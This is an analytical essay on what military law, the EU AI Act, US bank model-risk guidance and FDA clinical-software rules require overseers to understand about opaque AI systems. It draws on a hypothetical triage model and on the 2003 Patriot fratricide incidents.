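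According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 to get anti-drone systems to troops faster. Under it, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services can't review it again for that use unless a material change has made it riskier. Ten days is enough to read a test report but probably not to investigate a neural network, so any such investigation would have to happen before the 10 days begin. The ban on repeat reviews is sensible if two uses really are the same. But whether a move from desert to city counts as a material change depends on what the system responds to, which the lawyers may not know.

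### When opacity breaks the law

In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers examine whether opacity itself can be unlawful. They argue that militaries are pushed towards opaque models because they want to automate complicated tasks in changing, disorderly surroundings. Opacity can reduce foreseeability (how well people can anticipate what a weapon will do) and explainability (how well they can account for what it does). They trace how both effects bear on legal duties during a weapon's development, before its deployment and afterwards.

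They find that the law of war does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that a lack of foreseeability and explainability can prevent people from meeting key legal requirements, so using a fully opaque system could violate the law. They urge states to build in interpretability during development and to consider seriously how much transparency to give up for performance.

Both sides can therefore cite them in support. They hold that opacity is unlawful only through its consequences. This supports the behavioral reading wherever the duty is to foresee effects, because a commander who can foresee an opaque weapon's effects well enough has met that duty. However, they propose making the model itself easier to understand, which follows only if testing alone cannot make the effects foreseeable enough. Testing is enough for the classifier in clear weather, and a few more flights might be enough for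 the netted trucks.

Explainability has a firmer legal basis after an attack. States must suppress grave breaches of the law of war, which requires investigation. If the drone has hit an ambulance, investigators need to know whether the commander ignored a warning, the enemy planted a decoy, or the network mistook a red cross for something else. They can't determine this from a failure rate of 2 in 100, but they may be able to from recorded inputs and experiments on a copy of the network. If these are inconclusive, someone may have to examine the network's computations. The state therefore has a reason to keep engineers who can do so, though not a reason for operators to learn the skill themselves.

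The ICRC's test is broader than foreseeability. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All three requirements concern the weapon's effects, so the test doesn't require anyone to understand the network itself. Predicting effects takes behavioral understanding, while explaining why they occurred takes knowledge of the working principle and sometimes more. The word "sufficiently" again leaves the required degree unspecified.

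### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) kept revising a draft text. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban using such a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires.

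The requirement to *limit* effects matters because people can sometimes do it without predicting much. The draft suggests restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. If a weapon can engage at most $N$ times, and each engagement can harm at most $h$ civilians, then

$$\text{total harm}\le Nh$$

whatever its failure rate. A commander who knows little about an opaque weapon can therefore keep the damage bounded by letting it do little. The bound is no licence to use it, since he must still verify targets, and five wrongly chosen targets may be five too many.

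The draft is clearer about understanding than most other military texts because it includes the method for achieving it. Under the draft, states should use testing and evaluation, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use. They should also provide understandable interfaces. This passage is the best textual support for the behavioral reading in the military documents, because tests reveal behavior.

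But by the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft also included a subparagraph about whether systems should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a dispute over these terms. Mexico welcomed them as a foundation for human control. Peru wanted the *effects* of systems to be traceable and explainable. Australia, Singapore and others would accept such terms with a qualifier such as "adequately", because Australia's concern was that people could make lawful judgments. Ukraine, which was fighting a war, regarded predictability and reliability as common sense because any responsible user would want them.

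The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. In technical use, she said, traceability concerns reconstructing a system's data and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing an attack back to an accountable commander. She proposed keeping only explainability, in the sense of explaining the system's performance, behaviour and outputs to the people who make decisions about its development and use. This would have narrowed the audience without settling which kind of knowledge it needs. Explaining *performance* could mean showing a commander the table, while explaining *outputs* would mean saying why the classifier boxed the truck.

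The group adopted its final report, which is not a treaty, by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. In November, the states party to the convention met to decide what to do with the report. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but any one state can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

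### The texts compared

The table gives the most plausible reading of each text. "Doubtful" marks wording that supports more than one.

| Text | What it requires | Who must understand | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive, policy | Weapons "function as anticipated" | Testers, approving officials | Behavioral |
| Same, interfaces | "Readily understandable" | Trained operators | Behavioral |
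| Same, design | Technologies and data "explainable" | "Relevant personnel" | Doubtful: how people built it, the working principle, or mechanistic |
| Same, Traceable principle | "Appropriate understanding of the technology" | "Relevant personnel" | Doubtful: mainly how people built it |
| Same, training | "Functioning, capabilities, and limitations" | Operators, commanders | Behavioral and working principle |
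| White House memorandum | Reliability, robustness, controllability | Agencies | Behavioral |
| Same | Steerability | Agencies | Doubtful: behavioral or mechanistic |
| Same, training | Literacy on the AI frontier | "Relevant personnel" | Behavioral, but general |
| Targeting doctrine, as reported in NDTV | Caution about over-reliance | Commanders, staff | Behavioral |
| *Political Declaration* | "Capabilities and limitations" | People who use or approve the use of AI | Behavioral |
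| NATO principle | "Appropriately understandable" | Unspecified | Doubtful |
| UK principle | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | "Relevant individuals" | Varies by role; behavioral can suffice |
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 36 and 57 | Foreseeable effects, feasible precautions | Reviewing state; planners and commanders | Behavioral |
| ICRC test | Effects understood, predicted and explained | Unspecified | Behavioral and working principle |
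| GGE on LAWS draft of 2025 | Effects anticipated and limited; testing and training | States, commanders, operators | Behavioral |

None of the provisions in the table clearly requires mechanistic understanding, and none requires operators to have it. The provisions that might require it mainly concern engineers, program offices and the officials who approve weapons.

The Pentagon could clarify its own ambiguous clauses without a new law. The directive already makes its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing guidance on how AI systems can "demonstrate adherence" to the ethical principles, and for helping to turn those principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Such guidance could specify who the relevant personnel are and what they must be able to explain. To make "appropriate understanding" testable, it might require, for example, that a program's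 engineers can name the main cues a classifier relies on, show by experiment that it relies on them, and find the cause of a wrongful engagement within thirty days.

The directive's overdue update is the obvious place to define "explainable" and "functioning", which its glossary omits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions of autonomous weapons, whose meaning people cannot agree on. That would also help here, because those definitions determine which systems the training duties cover. The government's new testing methods could specify whether good outputs are enough to show steerability or whether someone must produce evidence from inside the model. NATO could answer the same question for its principle through a common certification standard.

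The law of war has no single office that can issue such guidance. States could specify in their military manuals what a commander must know before using an opaque weapon, and the Geneva experts have until 2028 to propose a common answer. The most useful clarification would be whether a commander may rely on a plausible account of how the weapon works when using it in conditions nobody has tested, or must wait for the tests.

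## What civilian law requires

Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than most of the military texts. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for credit scoring and for sorting emergency patients. The official text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

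- (a) "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) "correctly interpret" the system's output;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The provider must deliver a system that a competent person can understand in these ways, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to find such a person. Strictly speaking, the overseer has no duty here.

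### From "fully" to "properly"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter. It would have required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*. Nobody could have met this requirement. For the vehicle classifier, they would have had to know how it handles camouflage nets, paved roads and everything else that its test team never tried.

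The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had dropped the word "fully" by December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The final 2024 wording looks like a compromise that kept "relevant" but replaced "sufficiently" with "properly". Neither the article nor Recital 73, the explanatory passage on oversight that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* prints beside it, gives a reason for dropping "fully". The most likely reason is that no provider could honestly have promised full understanding of a neural network.

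The change reduces how much an overseer must know, but the required knowledge is still about the system's capacities and limitations. Under the proposal, someone could have argued that overseers need mechanistic understanding because a person who can't follow a network's computations doesn't "fully" understand what it can do. That argument is much weaker when the standard is a proper understanding of whatever is relevant to the system's use.

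Not everyone read even the proposal as requiring overseers to know how a system computes. The Berkman Klein Center applied it to a system that identifies students in Helsinki who may need extra support, and suggested that counterfactual explanations could meet the "fully understand" standard. Such an explanation states what change, such as better attendance, would lead the system to give a different result. The Center points out that people can use these explanations without understanding any algorithm. The suggestion is generous to providers, because explanations of individual students' results do not describe the limitations of the whole system. The Center also suggested that engineers describe the limits of the data and teachers learn which outputs to expect.

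Point (c) changed too. Under the proposal, overseers had to interpret the output in light of "the characteristics of the system and the interpretation tools and methods available". The adopted text drops the characteristics and mentions the tools only as an example.

### A nurse and a triage model

Suppose a hospital installs a neural network in its emergency department. It reads each arriving patient's age, symptoms, pulse, temperature and medical history, and marks the patient as urgent if it predicts a need for intensive care within 24 hours. A senior nurse oversees it. On a typical day 200 patients arrive, and 4 of them will need intensive care. In tests the model marked 92 of every 100 such patients as urgent, along with 15 of every 100 other patients. (These figures, too, are invented.)

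The Act covers this model. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If the model counts as a medical device, it must also comply with device law. The nurse's presence doesn't affect the classification because, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

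Point (a) ties understanding to a purpose, which is to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The nurse can't recognise unexpected performance unless she knows what to expect. From the test results, she can expect about

$$4\times0.92+196\times0.15\approx33$$

urgent marks a day. If 200 patients arrive every day and their cases are independent, the count will stay within 10 of that on roughly 19 days in 20. Fifty marks in one day would be a good reason to look for a fault, such as a new thermometer that reports temperatures in Fahrenheit.

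The daily count won't reveal every fault. Beta blockers, which many heart patients take, can keep the pulse down even when the patient is dangerously ill. A model that relies heavily on pulse may miss these patients, and one more missed patient a day would hardly change a total of 33. To guard against this, the nurse needs either to see separate test results for patients on beta blockers or to know that the model relies on pulse. Either would satisfy point (a), which requires her to understand a relevant limitation but doesn't restrict how anyone finds it.

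Point (c) is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, the nurse has to know what an output means. Let $C$ mean that a patient will need intensive care and $U$ that the model marks the patient as urgent. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who need intensive care, $s$ the share of those whom the model marks, and $f$ the share of the others whom it marks, then

$$P(C\mid U)=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.92\times0.02}{0.92\times0.02+0.15\times0.98}\approx0.11$$

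So only about one in nine patients marked "urgent" will need intensive care, and a nurse who takes the mark to mean "critically ill" has misinterpreted it. She would also be wrong to take its absence to mean "safe", since about 1 in 520 unmarked patients will need intensive care. She can learn both facts from test results alone.

On a wider reading, she also has to know why the model gave a particular output. Suppose it marks a young man with a sprained wrist as urgent. If her screen shows that his pulse contributed most to the result, she may notice that a colleague typed 190 instead of 90, which a table of error rates would not have shown her.

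*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) defends a reading close to this wider one, but of the proposal rather than the adopted text. The proposal specified in detail how providers must explain a system in general and never expressly mentioned explanations of single outputs. The paper argues that point (c) may still require those indirectly, because overseers need them to do their job. This is harder to argue under the adopted text, which mentions interpretation tools only as an example. But if the triage model comes with a tool that shows the main inputs, a nurse who can't read it will have trouble satisfying point (c).

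Even on the wider reading, nobody has to trace the network's computations, because an engineer could find out how much the pulse contributed by changing it and watching the result.

Under one of the strictest rules in Article 14, two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. They can do this by comparing photographs, so the rule doesn't require an explanation of how the network found the match. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

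### What the provider must disclose

The nurse depends on the provider for most of what she knows about the model. Article 13, quoted in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), requires the model to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and "use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the accuracy the provider measured and users can expect, the known circumstances that could affect it, and the known risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. These requirements cover most of what the behavioral position calls for.

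Article 13 also has two items on explanation, both qualified by "where applicable": the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret the output. If "where applicable" means "if the system has such an ability", a provider whose triage model lacks this ability has nothing to disclose under the first item. If it means "if users need an explanation", the same provider may be in breach. The lenient reading fits the grammar better, because a provider can't describe an ability its system lacks, but the provider must still meet the general standard of sufficient transparency.

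*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes three layers of duties, one of which is the instructions for use. Another is the provider's technical documentation, which covers the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability, and comes closer to the working principle than anything the nurse must be given. The third, Article 86, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. Unlike the data-protection right to information about "the logic involved" in automated decisions, it plainly covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help.

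A patient who became seriously ill after six hours in the waiting room might use this right. The hospital would have to explain what part the model's output played in the decision to let him wait. It could hardly do so meaningfully without knowing what the nurse saw on her screen and how much she relied on it. If she simply followed the model, the main elements of the decision might include the inputs that affected the model's output, such as a normal pulse, and the hospital would need some way to identify those inputs.

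Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't define competence. The triage nurse presumably needs some training in how the model goes wrong, as well as knowledge of emergency medicine, because she will recognise many errors by looking at the patient. She probably doesn't need research skills in neural networks, which few hospitals could find among their staff. This is another reason to doubt Kästner and Crook's claim that Article 14 overseers need to know a system's internal organisation in detail.

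A provider's explanations are harder to check than its error rates. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that the provider decides what becomes visible and that no outsider checks whether its explanations are accurate. The hospital can compare a claimed error rate with its own patients' outcomes, but it can't as easily check a claim about why the model marked a particular patient.

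### Whether the Act mandates explainable AI

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, some people argued that providers would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones, and others that explainable-AI techniques might help them comply. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argue that the Act neither requires such techniques nor bans black-box models. It pursues its aims through human oversight and transparency, including documentation.

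They also make the practical argument that explainable-AI techniques are still the subject of intense research and have technical limitations. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* summarises their findings that explanations can be unstable, lack a standard method of evaluation, and can increase automation bias. Automation bias is the most awkward of these problems for the view that Article 14 requires explanations. A nurse who sees a plausible reason beside each mark may examine the patient less carefully, so a tool that helps with point (c) may make point (b) harder to satisfy.

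Other readers of the proposal disagreed about whether it required explainability. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), there was arguably no duty to make even high-risk systems explainable. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) found such a duty in Article 13 and cited as confirmation the rule that instructions must cover a system's "characteristics, capabilities, and limitations of performance". That rule is weak support, since a provider can describe limitations of performance with a table of error rates. The paper's argument from Article 14 is stronger, because an overseer who has to interpret individual outputs may need explanations of them.

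The final Act gave supporters of explainability two provisions that the Commission's proposal lacked, Article 86 and the item in Article 13 about explaining output. Nannini (2024) holds that the final Act mandates explainability and requires providers to ensure explanations of both the system's operation and its individual outputs. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) maintains that the Act doesn't refer to explainability and sets no tangible threshold for transparency. It quotes the 2021 wording of Article 13, but its complaint about the missing threshold still applies.

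Part of this dispute is about what "explainability" means. The Act requires it in the sense that a hospital must be able to tell a patient the main elements of a decision, but no provision clearly requires software to explain every output or somebody to be able to follow a model's computations. Panigutti and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds after the later amendments, though the Act now creates a stronger practical need for the techniques it doesn't mandate. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher interviewed in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warned that oversight is difficult when nobody can understand how a model reaches its decisions, and thought the Act might push developers to do more research on the problem.

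### Later dates and missing guidance

The Act's high-risk rules were to apply to providers and hospitals from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them shortly before that date. According to Osborne Clarke, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14(4).

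The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) help people decide which systems are high-risk. They don't settle what an overseer of such a system has to know, which the Commission has left to later guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither set will be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

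European standards bodies are also writing technical standards for the Act. These may matter more from day to day, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) explains that the standards are hard to write because the Act covers so many techniques and uses that a rule general enough for all of them may be of little help with any. CERRE proposes that general rules should define the main categories of information that providers must disclose.

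The high-risk rules can also cover generative models. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that a general-purpose chatbot may fall under them if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If our hospital built its triage system on such a chatbot, the nurse would need the same understanding as before, but it would be less clear who could give it to her. The chatbot's developer may never have tested it on emergency patients, and the hospital, by changing the chatbot's purpose, might take on the developer's duties without knowing what the developer knows about it.

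### Conceptual soundness in banks

American bank regulators seem to ask for more than a record of a model's successes and failures. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on faulty or misused models. They asked banks to review a model's "conceptual soundness" as well as its outcomes. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps both reviews.

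Outcomes analysis is behavioral, because a bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For example, it might check how many of the borrowers given a 5 per cent risk of default went on to default. A review of conceptual soundness examines how people built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and tests. For a traditional loan model, a reviewer can ask whether the way the formula adds up income, debts and past defaults makes sense.

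A neural network has no such formula to review. The 2026 guidance addresses this by stating that, for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. Interpretability measures might show which inputs the network relies on, which is knowledge of the working principle, but benchmarking only compares its outputs with those of other models. A bank could therefore use benchmarking to review an opaque model's conceptual soundness without anyone learning what the model relies on, let alone how it computes its outputs.

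The review can still reveal faults that outcomes analysis would miss. The guidance doesn't apply to hospitals, but suppose our hospital followed it. The developers trained the triage model to predict which patients would enter intensive care. On some nights the unit was full and very ill patients stayed elsewhere, so they were recorded as not needing intensive care. An outcomes analysis that used the same records would repeat the mistake and might show excellent accuracy. A reviewer who asked how the developers had defined "needs intensive care" could find the problem in an afternoon, without running the network.

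The guidance calls such questioning "effective challenge" and says it should come from objective experts with enough independence and influence to get changes made. In the hospital, a specialist reviewer would do this. The nurse would need "a clear understanding of a model's limitations", which is roughly what point (a) of the AI Act requires.

If the hospital had bought the model, the reviewer might never see its code or training data, because vendors may keep them secret. Under the guidance, a bank in this position should still understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and monitor its results. In practice, the bank would have to combine the vendor's documents with its own tests.

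The guidance is advisory. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that summarises them, although the language model is probably harder to understand. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. For now, their guidance doesn't define what conceptual soundness would mean for a frontier model.

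### A basis that a doctor can review

A US rule on medical software comes closer to requiring reasons. Under 21 U.S.C. 360j(o), some software that advises health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a medical device since 2016. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart monitor trace. It must support a professional's judgement rather than replace it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

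The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US agency that regulates medical devices, sets out how developers can meet this last condition. They should identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language its general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may use another method if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's recommendations.

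One of the FDA's examples shows why good test results aren't enough. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, summarized its performance, and clearly identified its users and patients. It still fails the FDA's test because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, or whether the training and test data were independent and resembled her own patients. She also gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

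A doctor who knew only how often the program was right would have behavioral understanding, which the FDA treats as insufficient. She also needs facts about the data, which are partly behavioral because they bear on whether the results will hold for her patients. And she needs to know which variables the program used, which is knowledge of its working principle applied to one patient. She doesn't need to know how the network combined those variables.

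What counts as a "basis" is less clear. Suppose a language model recommends an additional ultrasound and writes that the patient has dense breast tissue and a family history of cancer. The doctor can check both facts and look up the relevant guideline. She has then reviewed a good justification, but the model may have arrived at the recommendation in some other way. The FDA's references to inputs "used to generate the recommendations" and variables that influenced them suggest that the basis has to be what actually produced the recommendation. A justification she can verify might be good enough for this patient, but it would be less useful for predicting what the model will recommend for the next one.

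The guidance has no separate rule for generative models. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, an industry group, interprets the guidance as applying the same test to statistical models, rule-based software and generative AI. That interpretation fits the statute, whose conditions concern what the software does and what the professional can review, regardless of the technique that produced the output.

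The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions. The FDA thinks a professional who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure also increases automation bias. According to Covington, the 2026 revision moved this limit from the condition about recommendations to the condition about independent review, but the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time-critical". It does give examples. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, if it meets the other conditions, but it does intend to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury. An alarm for sepsis is a device, and so is a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

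The triage model would almost certainly be a device too, because the nurse has only minutes and the model predicts a need for intensive care within 24 hours. It can't qualify for the exemption, so this rule doesn't require that she be able to review the basis for its marks. Instead, the manufacturer may have to satisfy the FDA that the model is safe and effective, depending on how risky the FDA considers that kind of device. American law thus accepts a regulator's review of the product where a doctor or nurse can't review each recommendation. Defenders of the behavioral position can cite this arrangement. It is also consistent with Wood's doubt that explanations are much use to a soldier with only seconds to read them.

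### What would settle the doubtful texts

The table applies each text to the triage model. The row on bank guidance assumes that the hospital follows it voluntarily.

| Text | What someone would have to know about the triage model | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | The nurse: how many urgent marks to expect, and which patients the model tends to miss | Behavioral |
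| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | The nurse: that "urgent" means about a one-in-nine chance of needing intensive care, and perhaps which inputs led to a mark | Doubtful: behavioral, or also the reasons for an output |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider: tested accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information for explaining outputs | Behavioral, with a doubtful addition |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The hospital: the model's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Reasons for a decision |
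| US bank guidance of 2026 | A reviewer: design, data and outcomes; the nurse: limitations | Behavioral and how people built it; the working principle is optional |
| US clinical software exemption | Nothing for this model, which is too urgent to qualify; for a slower tool, the doctor: data, inputs and key variables | Working principle and reasons for an output |

None of these texts requires anyone to trace a network's computations. The clinical software exemption most clearly requires more than behavioral understanding, but a developer can avoid that requirement by having the software regulated as a device.

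Only the Court of Justice can finally settle what point (c) of Article 14(4) means. A national court might ask it whether an overseer who doesn't know the main inputs behind an output can "correctly interpret" that output. Once the high-risk rules apply, the question could arise when an authority orders a provider to withdraw an opaque system. A patient's claim under Article 86 might lead to a ruling on how much a hospital must find out about a model's reasons. In the United States, the FDA could define "time-critical" and specify whether a written justification counts as a basis if the model didn't use it. The bank regulators could state when benchmarking is an adequate substitute for finding out what a model relies on.

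A technical standard could resolve the practical part of the question sooner than a court could. For triage models, it could require providers to test whether nurses who see the main inputs catch more of the model's errors than nurses who see only its marks and error rates. If they do, providers should have to show the inputs. Otherwise, the narrow reading of point (c) is better for triage, because the extra information would take up nurses' time without making patients safer.

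## Whether knowing how a system works helps people foresee its failures

A test of whether nurses catch more errors when they see a model's main inputs would resemble earlier experiments with apartment prices, mazes and aircraft silhouettes. The military evidence is older and comes from accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, so someone could have explained how it classified targets, but it still misled its crews.

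### A jet classified as a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery tracked it and displayed the symbol for a radar-homing anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe signal. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The Tornado should have answered the signal, but its transponder had a fault, probably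 a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could also have used an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, but nobody had loaded it. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew had poor information about other aircraft in the air.

The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or recognising false alarms.

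*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one of several causes, along with the criteria and the training. The British account is more convincing, because a system that can mistake a descending jet with no transponder signal for a missile will eventually encounter a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

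The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

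The ratio matters for the same reason it did on the road where civilian trucks outnumbered military vehicles. Even if the Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), almost a third of its missile warnings would have been false. Its actual record was not much better. Two of its 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*).

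### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave them a chance to check a track again before firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 flying nearby.

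The officer either didn't know that his order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. He was missing a single entry in a state transition matrix, which would have shown that in automatic mode a launcher with a target goes from ready to firing without another order. He could have learned this from a manual or by watching one exercise. Knowing the consequences of one's own interventions is one part of epistemic access.

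### What the crews lacked

The shootdowns are a poor argument for teaching crews the Patriot's code. The engineers knew the code, but the Tornado was still shot down. One sentence of behavioral knowledge might have saved it: a descending friendly aircraft that doesn't answer the friend-or-foe signal can briefly look like an anti-radiation missile. The Army had evidence for such a warning. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The Defense Science Board added that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

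Knowing how the Patriot worked could also have helped, though perhaps more for planners than for the battery's crew. A planner who knew that the Patriot judged targets by flight profile could have compared its criteria with the published approach to the base and seen that they overlapped, without anyone having to observe a failure first. The Ministry of Defence says the Tornado might have taken a different route if the approach procedures had allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

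Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, wants operators to have both kinds of knowledge. They must understand how automated systems "work" and how the control algorithms determine what the systems do. They must also learn from experience when to trust a system and when to examine it more closely, and their trust should always be specific to the situation. Neither requirement involves tracing computations. He criticises the Army for relying on rote drills and recommends training on "tough cases".

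Hawley had warned about the problem in a 1992 paper on air defense, which drew on research about people who supervise automation. An officer on the Army's investigating team told him years later that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is the only source for this remark, but the warning is instructive because it rested largely on knowledge of how people behave around machines. He says specialists like him can predict well what kinds of errors will happen, but are very poor at predicting when or how often.

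The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors teach crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events went off-script. This might mean that crews who learn a list of known failures don't cope well with new ones. Hawley also reports that courses were too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and these problems might explain the incidents too.

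Better-informed crews may not have been the best remedy. Ding (2024) argues that procurement officials' and contractors' choices about how to develop software were central to the risk of accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns, though he doesn't deny that human error played a part. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, likewise treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that an operator can do little about once a system is in service. The Tornado case gives this view some support, because the Patriot crew might never have seen the symbol if the programmers had fitted the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry thought they should.

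### Aegis crews and a Soviet officer

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can also fire automatically, but in his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes crews who treat it very differently. They write rules, known as doctrine, that specify which threats the system may engage and how much human approval each engagement needs, and they test these rules before use. On this account, the automation carries out decisions the captain has made in advance, and the crew know its working principle because they wrote much of it.

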